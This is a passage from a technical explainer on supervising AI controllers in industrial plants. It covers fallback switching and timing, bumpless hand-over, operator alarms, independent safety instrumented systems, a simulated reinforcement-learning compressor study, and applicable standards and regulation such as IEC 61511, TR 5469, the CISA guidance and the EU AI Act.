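Here h covers the whole delay from one check until the fallback takes effect, including the time to read the sensors and transfer control.

| Delay h | Highest x at which waiting for the next check is safe |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.81 |
| 0.3 | 0.48 |
| 0.5 | 0.21 |
| 0.7 | Below zero |

With a delay of 0.7, the plant could pass the point of no return even if it started at its normal operating point. The disturbances of up to 0.2 considered earlier reduce the limit for recovery to x = 0.8 and lower the threshold for a delay of 0.1 from 0.81 to 0.61.

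TR 5469 likewise says, in general terms, that a monitor should switch to the back-up while the plant can still reach a safe state, because inertia or instability may carry the plant past a limit after the switch. An alarm set exactly at the limit is therefore too late for most plants.

The Simplex argument holds however the supervisor works, so it applies equally to a language model and a search program. But it requires working sensors, a working actuator and a correctly calculated recovery region. If the valve has jammed or the temperature sensor is wrong, the fallback may fail for the same reason as the supervisor.

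### Switching without a jump

Most supervisors leave the inner controllers in place, so switching to the fallback changes only the source of the targets. Suppose the supervisor had set the chilled-water target to 50°F and the fallback rules set it to 44°F. With the controller gain of −5 points per °F used earlier, an immediate change would open the valve by 30 points. To avoid this jump, the fallback starts from the current target and changes it gradually. At half a degree a minute, the target reaches 44°F in 12 minutes.

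If the supervisor's target was out of reach, the fallback should start from the measured value instead of the target. For example, if the water is stuck at 46°F when the target is 40°F, starting the fallback at 40°F would keep the chiller at full power for no reason.

A hand-over needs more care when the fallback includes a controller that was previously idle, as it would in a data centre where a learned policy has replaced the PID loops. The idle controller's accumulated term must match the present position of the actuator:

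accumulated term = actual valve position − K × error

If the valve is 60% open, K is −5 and the error is −2°F, the proportional term contributes 10 points, so the accumulated term must be 50 to keep it there. If that term is still at an old value of 30, the valve drops to 40% at the switch, even though the water is already too warm. The idle controller should continuously recalculate the accumulated term from the real valve position, which also prevents windup.

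A smooth hand-over matches the terms so that the valve stays where the failed supervisor put it. This is sensible after a lost signal but dangerous near a limit. In the drifting plant at x = 0.8, for example, the fallback has to apply full effort immediately. Engineers can use a gradual hand-over for communication faults and an immediate one when the plant approaches a limit.

Designers also have to decide when the supervisor may resume control. If it resumes as soon as the readings look normal, it may cause the same problem again, and the plant can switch back and forth between the supervisor and the backup controller. A minimum waiting time limits how often this happens. A manual restart, as in the commercial cooling trials, gives someone a chance to find the cause first.

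### Alarms and operators

*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) is joint guidance from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight partner agencies in seven countries. Operational technology means the computer systems that monitor or control physical equipment, including building management systems. The guidance recommends keeping a person in the loop for critical actions and warns that when AI directly influences control, problems can escalate before operators notice them.

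An operator asked to approve nearly 300 decisions a day will probably stop examining them. A more realistic design requires approval only for unusual changes and sets alarms early enough for a person to respond. If a tank warms by 0.1°C a minute and must stay below 29°C, an alarm at 28°C gives the operator ten minutes, minus the time the tank takes to respond to the correction.

Operators also need practice. CISA warns that heavy reliance on AI can erode the manual skills people need when it fails, and recommends training operators to check its outputs against other evidence, such as separate sensors. The fallback rules can also become outdated if nobody runs them while the equipment changes. The daily alternation in the cooling trials also kept the old rules in regular use.

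### Independent protection

The last automatic layer is the safety instrumented system, which stops equipment or moves it to a safe state when a measurement crosses a hard limit. It normally has its own sensors, logic and shut-off valves. IEC 61511, the international standard for these systems in the process industries, requires enough independence from the ordinary control system that a failure in that system doesn't compromise the safety function.

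If the supervisor and the protection system share a sensor, a single fault can disable both. Suppose the protection system fails one time in 100 when the plant needs it, and the shared temperature sensor starts to read 20°C too low. The supervisor overheats the vessel, and the shutdown doesn't occur. The one-in-100 figure doesn't apply here because the fault that caused the overheating also prevented the shutdown.

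IEC 61511 has no category for a learned supervisor that only sets targets, so engineers would treat it as part of the ordinary control system. Unless that system meets the standard's requirements, they may not assume that it causes dangerous failures less often than once in 100,000 hours, or about 11 years. A good trial record doesn't justify assuming a lower rate and installing weaker protection.

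### A supervisor above compressor protection

In *Reinforcement Learning Supervisory Control with Fuzzy-Logic Reward for Multistage Gas Compression*, Torraca Neto, Giraldo and colleagues (2026) kept the supervisor separate from protection in a simulated offshore gas platform. The platform splits natural gas into a treated stream for export and one rich in carbon dioxide (CO₂) for reinjection, and compresses both.

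If too little gas flows through a centrifugal compressor for the pressure it has to deliver, the flow can repeatedly reverse. This reversal, called surge, can cause serious damage within seconds. An anti-surge controller prevents it by opening a valve that returns gas from the outlet to the inlet.

The learned policy reads 28 values and adjusts five set-points, one for bypass flow and four for pressures. It can change each set-point only by a limited amount at a time. It can't override the PI controllers, anti-surge protection or safety logic, which are unchanged.

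In the test, 400 seconds in, gas production rose suddenly by 20 kg/s. With the policy, total tracking error was about 54% lower than with the same PI controllers at fixed set-points. The policy came within 4 to 5% of a nonlinear predictive controller, which needed about 55 times as much computing time. All results came from a simplified simulation that left out sensor noise and equipment ageing. Training runs covered only 300 seconds, so they may never have included the test disturbance.

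The policy also broke the limits on compressor discharge temperature more often, and by a larger total amount, than either alternative. It had 80 to 90% more violations than the predictive controller, with a total size about 40% greater. Violations were most frequent at the third CO₂ compression stage, where the limit was 420 K. Training had included these limits only as penalties. The cap on each change didn't prevent the violations, and anti-surge protection guards against a different hazard. Torraca Neto and colleagues conclude that a real installation would need hard constraints or a filter on the policy's actions.

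### More demands on the same protection

A supervisor can make a plant more dangerous without changing its protection system, by running the plant closer to the point at which that system acts. Each time the plant reaches that point, it places a demand on the protection system, which may have a hidden fault at that moment.

Suppose a compressor's highest temperature each day follows a normal distribution, and the shutdown system fails on one demand in 100.

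| Average daily peak, in standard deviations below the trip point | Demands on protection | Demands that protection fails to stop |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | One in 86 years | One in about 8,600 years |
| 3 | One in 2 years | One in about 200 years |

Moving the average peak one standard deviation closer makes an unprotected event about 43 times as likely, even though the shutdown system is as reliable as before. At 2.5 standard deviations, there would be more than two demands a year. IEC 61511 classes a protection function as low-demand only if it has no more than one demand a year, so engineers would have to redo the safety calculation with a different method.

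The compressor study penalised unnecessary gas recycling during training, but its comparison doesn't include how often the anti-surge valves had to act. An owner should record how often they act before and after installing a supervisor. According to Control Global's *Discussing an advanced method of control and protection of compressors*, the necessary surge margin depends on the size and speed of the anti-surge valve and the length of the recycle pipe. If a supervisor uses up part of that margin to save energy, the valve may open too late to prevent surge.

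### Which rules reach a supervisor that only sets targets

TR 5469 sorts uses of AI into levels, from A, where the AI is part of a safety-related system, to D, where it has no effect on a safety function. Level C covers AI that isn't part of the safety function but can affect it indirectly. The report's example is AI that raises or lowers the demand rate on a safety system. A supervisor that moves a compressor towards its trip point fits level C. To claim level D, an owner would have to show that separation and limits on the supervisor's behaviour prevent any such effect.

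The level also restricts how the system may learn. In the report's example classification, levels A to C allow learning only during development, while level D also allows it during operation. A supervisor that retrains every day on a working plant would therefore seem to be allowed only if it has no effect on protection. The report states that, when it was published, no suitable approach was known at levels A to C for AI that existing standards and additional methods can't adequately assess. Deep-learning models may fall into this group.

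TR 5469 is only advisory. Its successor, TS 22440, will have three parts. According to *Artificial intelligence*, a project page from the German standards body DIN, the first part sets requirements, including requirements for conventional safety functions that protect a system using AI, and the second gives guidance. The third, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, contains examples and was still a committee draft when voting on it closed on 11 April 2026.

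The guidance from CISA and its partners applies to target-setting supervisors most plainly, because it covers machine learning and language models throughout operational technology. It tells owners to:

- provide a way back to conventional automation or manual control;
- set thresholds for switching away from the AI;
- include AI failures, and how to bypass or replace the system, in their safety and incident procedures.

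It also advises that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these settings, but all of its advice is voluntary. Its worked example of monitoring is a maintenance program that only reads plant data, so owners get little detail on how to hand over a control loop.

The EU AI Act is binding, but it covers fewer supervisors. Its high-risk uses include AI safety components in critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. An amending law that entered into force in July 2026 postponed the duties for these uses from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The duties for AI safety components in products covered by certain EU safety laws now apply from 2 August 2028.

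As adopted in 2024, the Act defines a safety component as one that performs a safety function or whose failure endangers people or property. According to its explanatory text, such components in critical infrastructure directly protect the system or people but aren't necessary for the system to operate. A supervisor that only chooses cheaper targets for a heating network probably doesn't fit this description, although the owner may have to show that a bad target couldn't endanger anyone. A learned filter that blocks dangerous targets in the same network is more likely to count as a safety component. The infrastructure list normally wouldn't cover a hotel's chiller supervisor.
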